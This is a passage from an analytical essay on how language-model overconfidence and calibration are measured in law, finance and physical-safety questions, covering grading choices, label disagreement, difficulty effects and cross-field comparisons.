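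LegalBench's citizenship questions ask about the law on 1 January 2020. Stating the date keeps the reference answers correct when laws change, but the test then measures accuracy on the law of 2020. If a country has since begun to allow dual nationality, a model that gives the current rule with 95% confidence is scored as confidently wrong, though its answer would be right for a user asking about current law. Leaving out the date is worse, because the reference answer can become outdated without anyone noticing.

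Courts and lawyers disagree about what some laws and contracts mean. Suppose seven of ten experts would say that a clause lets a tenant sublet, and the benchmark's reference answer is "yes". A model that says "yes" with 70% confidence gets a squared error of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one that says "yes" with 100% confidence gets zero. Scoring against a single answer therefore favors the model whose confidence doesn't reflect the disagreement. If the evaluator uses the experts' 70% as the label instead, the first model's error is zero and the second's is 0.09.

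Labeling each answer with the share of experts who endorse it is expensive because every question needs several opinions. Leaving out disputed questions and reporting how many there were is cheaper, but the results then apply only to settled law.

Grading adds uncertainty even when the law is clear. In the study of statute questions described earlier, GPT-4o's accuracy was ten points lower when an LLM judge graded the answers than when people did.

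### Financial calculations

Financial questions are of two quite different kinds. Some ask for a number that anyone can recalculate, and others ask for advice.

FinQA belongs to the first kind. Financial experts wrote its questions about the earnings reports of large American companies, and a model has to find figures in the text or a table and combine them. The reference answer is the result of a short program, such as one that divides one figure by another. Rounding and units complicate grading, even though the reference answer is computed.

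Suppose a question asks for the percentage increase in revenue from $812 million to $871 million. The exact result is 7.266...%, and the reference answer is "7.27". The table shows how two simple graders would score four replies based only on the number.

| Reply | Must equal 7.27 | Must be within 1% of 7.27 | Actually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7.27%" | Right | Right | Yes |
| "7.3%" | Wrong | Right | Yes, with less precision |
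| "0.0727" | Wrong | Wrong | Yes, written as a fraction |
| "$7.27 million" | Right | Right | No, wrong unit |

A wider tolerance fixes the second row but not the third or fourth. For those, the grader has to convert units before comparing numbers.

Such choices could explain part of the poor finance result. The models in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' benchmark, excluding Magistral, got 26% to 37% of the FinQA questions right. In *Fin-R1* (2025), which introduces a small model for financial reasoning, five models scored between 68% and 76% on the same question set. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence. But Fin-R1 has just 7 billion parameters, and the others include general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, so better models alone probably don't explain a gap of over 30 points.

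Khanmohammadi and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to check whether the final answer matched the reference, but their published instructions include no tolerance for rounding or rule for units. Replies also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off some long calculations before the result.

The effect on measured overconfidence could be very large. If a model's average confidence is 90%, its overconfidence gap is 53 points at 37% accuracy and 20 points at 70% accuracy. Evaluators should therefore regrade a sample of the model's wrong answers by hand, sort them into wrong calculations and wrong formats, and report both. It would also help to state the tolerance in the confidence question, such as "How likely is your answer to be within 1% of the correct figure?"

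### Financial advice

In September 2026, many headlines reported that chatbots fail most financial questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes the study behind them, "Artificial Authority" by Saturn. Saturn is a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in how general chatbots compare with professional advice.

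Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on topics such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time on average. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall pass rate, at 61%.

A reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so a failed reply was not necessarily false. Just over half of the failures were omissions. A fabricated rule was the recorded fault in 6.1% of failures (roughly 3 or 4 in every 100 replies), and an outdated regulation in 2.3% (about 1 in every 100 replies). An omitted deadline can cost someone money, but leaving out a warning is a different mistake from inventing a tax allowance.

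The published results measure correctness but not confidence. Saturn observed that wrong answers had the same fluent and authoritative tone as right ones. This would be important evidence of poor discrimination if raters had scored the tone without knowing which answers were wrong. Randall reports no such ratings or confidence numbers, so the 57% failure rate can't be converted into an overconfidence gap.

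Adding a confidence question to this test would be difficult. Suppose a passing reply needs five separate facts, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, the reply has a 0.9⁵ = 0.59 chance of passing. A model that reports its 90% confidence in each fact would look overconfident by 31 points, even though it is calibrated on the individual facts. The model also answers without access to the grader's list of warnings and deadlines.

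A better design would ask the model for its confidence in each important claim, grade the claims one by one, and score completeness separately. A simpler measurement could use the existing data. Saturn ran each question five times, so an evaluator could use how often a model repeats the same figure as a measure of its confidence, as Cole and colleagues did with trivia questions.

### Questions where a wrong answer can injure someone

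There are hardly any results on everyday physical safety. The benchmarks above have no section on mixing cleaning products, electrical wiring, first aid or handling laboratory chemicals. LabSafety Bench tests knowledge of laboratory hazards, but it scores only whether models answer correctly, so it doesn't measure overconfidence.

Results from other fields are a poor substitute for direct measurements. In medicine, Handler and colleagues found that models reacted much more to obvious danger signs than to missing information. Someone who asks whether it is safe to drill into a wall may mention no danger signs and leave out where the cables run. Models could plausibly answer too readily here as well, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

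As with missed cancers and false alarms, errors in one direction are far more dangerous than in the other. Imagine a test with 100 pairs of household products, of which 50 are dangerous to mix:

- Model A calls every pair dangerous with 95% confidence. It is right half the time, so its overconfidence gap is 45 points, but nobody who follows its advice gets hurt.
- Model B gives 95% confidence to every answer and gets 95 right. Its gap is zero. If its five errors are all dangerous pairs that it calls safe, it gives five people confident advice that could injure them.

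Model A is useless as an adviser because it can't distinguish safe pairs from dangerous ones, a failure that only shows up if the test includes safe pairs. But the model with the larger overconfidence gap carries the lower risk of injury. Here too, an evaluator should report dangerous errors separately.

A rater who judges confidence from the wording would also have to ignore standard warnings such as "wear gloves and ventilate the room", just as they would have to ignore "consult a doctor" in medical replies.

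### Are models worse calibrated where the stakes are high?

A fair test of this claim would need equally difficult questions and the same answer format, grader and elicitation procedure in every field, because a difference in any one of these can make the results differ between fields.

Because of the hard-easy effect, a model can look more overconfident in one field than in another only because the test is harder. Suppose that in both law and history, a model gets 90% of easy questions right with 92% confidence, and 40% of hard ones right with 70% confidence. If the law test has 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, the model's accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 74%, a gap of 24 points. If the history test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, its accuracy is 80% and its average confidence is 88%, a gap of 8 points. The model looks about three times as overconfident in law, even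 though it behaves identically in both fields.

Answer formats that allow lucky guesses can make a model's confidence look less informative. Suppose a model knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest, and its confidence is always high when it knows and low when it guesses. Its AUROC is 1 on free-text questions, where guesses almost never succeed. The AUROC falls to 0.86 with four options, where it guesses 15 answers correctly, and to 0.79 with yes-or-no questions, where it guesses 30 correctly. LegalBench's low AUROC may therefore be partly due to its many yes-or-no questions.

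Strict grading of financial figures and letter matching on law exams will mark different shares of correct answers wrong, and each such error widens the measured gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

In the two medical exam studies of 2024-era models, GPT-4o's average confidence was 63% under one elicitation procedure and 89% under the other, although its accuracy was the same.

The table shows how far three comparisons across fields meet these conditions. The third, the AA-Omniscience benchmark, penalises wrong answers and lets models abstain.

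| Comparison | Confidence | Difficulty | Format | Grader | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Stated and estimated | Very different | Different | Different | Same |
| Szelestey and colleagues | Not measured | Two levels, not matched between fields | Same | Same | None |
| AA-Omniscience | Only answer or abstain | Not matched | Same | Same | Same |

Szelestey and colleagues tested whether language models correct false statements about health, finance and law. Each prompt opens with a phrase such as "As we know", states something false as fact, and then asks a question. There are 200 prompts about health and 100 each about finance and law, half of them basic and half advanced. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a reader of the reply would realise that the statement was false. Qwen3's 80-billion-parameter model did best, correcting 94.7% of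 the false statements on average after the researchers excluded meaningless replies. Results varied between fields.

But the confidence in this experiment is the user's, not the model's. The difficulty levels also aren't comparable across fields, because the health items come from a collection of fact-checked claims that the researchers divided by hand, the advanced finance items come from textbooks, and the legal items come from answers on a law forum. With 50 questions at each level in law and finance, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between the fields could be due to chance.

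None of the three comparisons can show that models are worse calibrated in high-stakes fields. Hard questions and doubtful labels would produce the pattern in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results even if the subject made no difference. Calibration also varies within a field. In the 2026 study of 20 medical specialties, which used one format and one procedure, the average calibration error ranged from 4 to 14 points. A single figure for "medicine" or "law" therefore depends heavily on which parts of the field the questions cover.

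The claim could still be true, and testing it properly would need little new data. MMLU-Pro, the sixth test set in the benchmark, has 1,080 questions on law, 807 on health, 843 on economics, 1,299 on physics, 499 on philosophy and 381 on history. They all have lettered options, so the same rule can grade them. The researchers have released the models' answers, the correctness labels and the code for their confidence methods, so anyone could run one elicitation procedure on every subject and compare the results.

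The remaining step is to compare subjects on questions of similar difficulty. An evaluator could sort the questions by how many other models get them right, then compare law with philosophy, or health with physics, within each level of difficulty. The sorting needs to use other models because selecting questions that the tested model missed would by itself create an overconfidence gap. With about 1,000 law questions, the margin of error for accuracy would be around 3 points before sorting, and wider within each level.

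Even this test would cover only exam questions with fixed options, so a fair result would not show how models behave when someone asks an open question about a lease, a pension or a smell of gas. Chandak and colleagues also found that a model can often pick the right MMLU-Pro option without seeing the question, and the clues that make this possible may be stronger in some subjects than in others.
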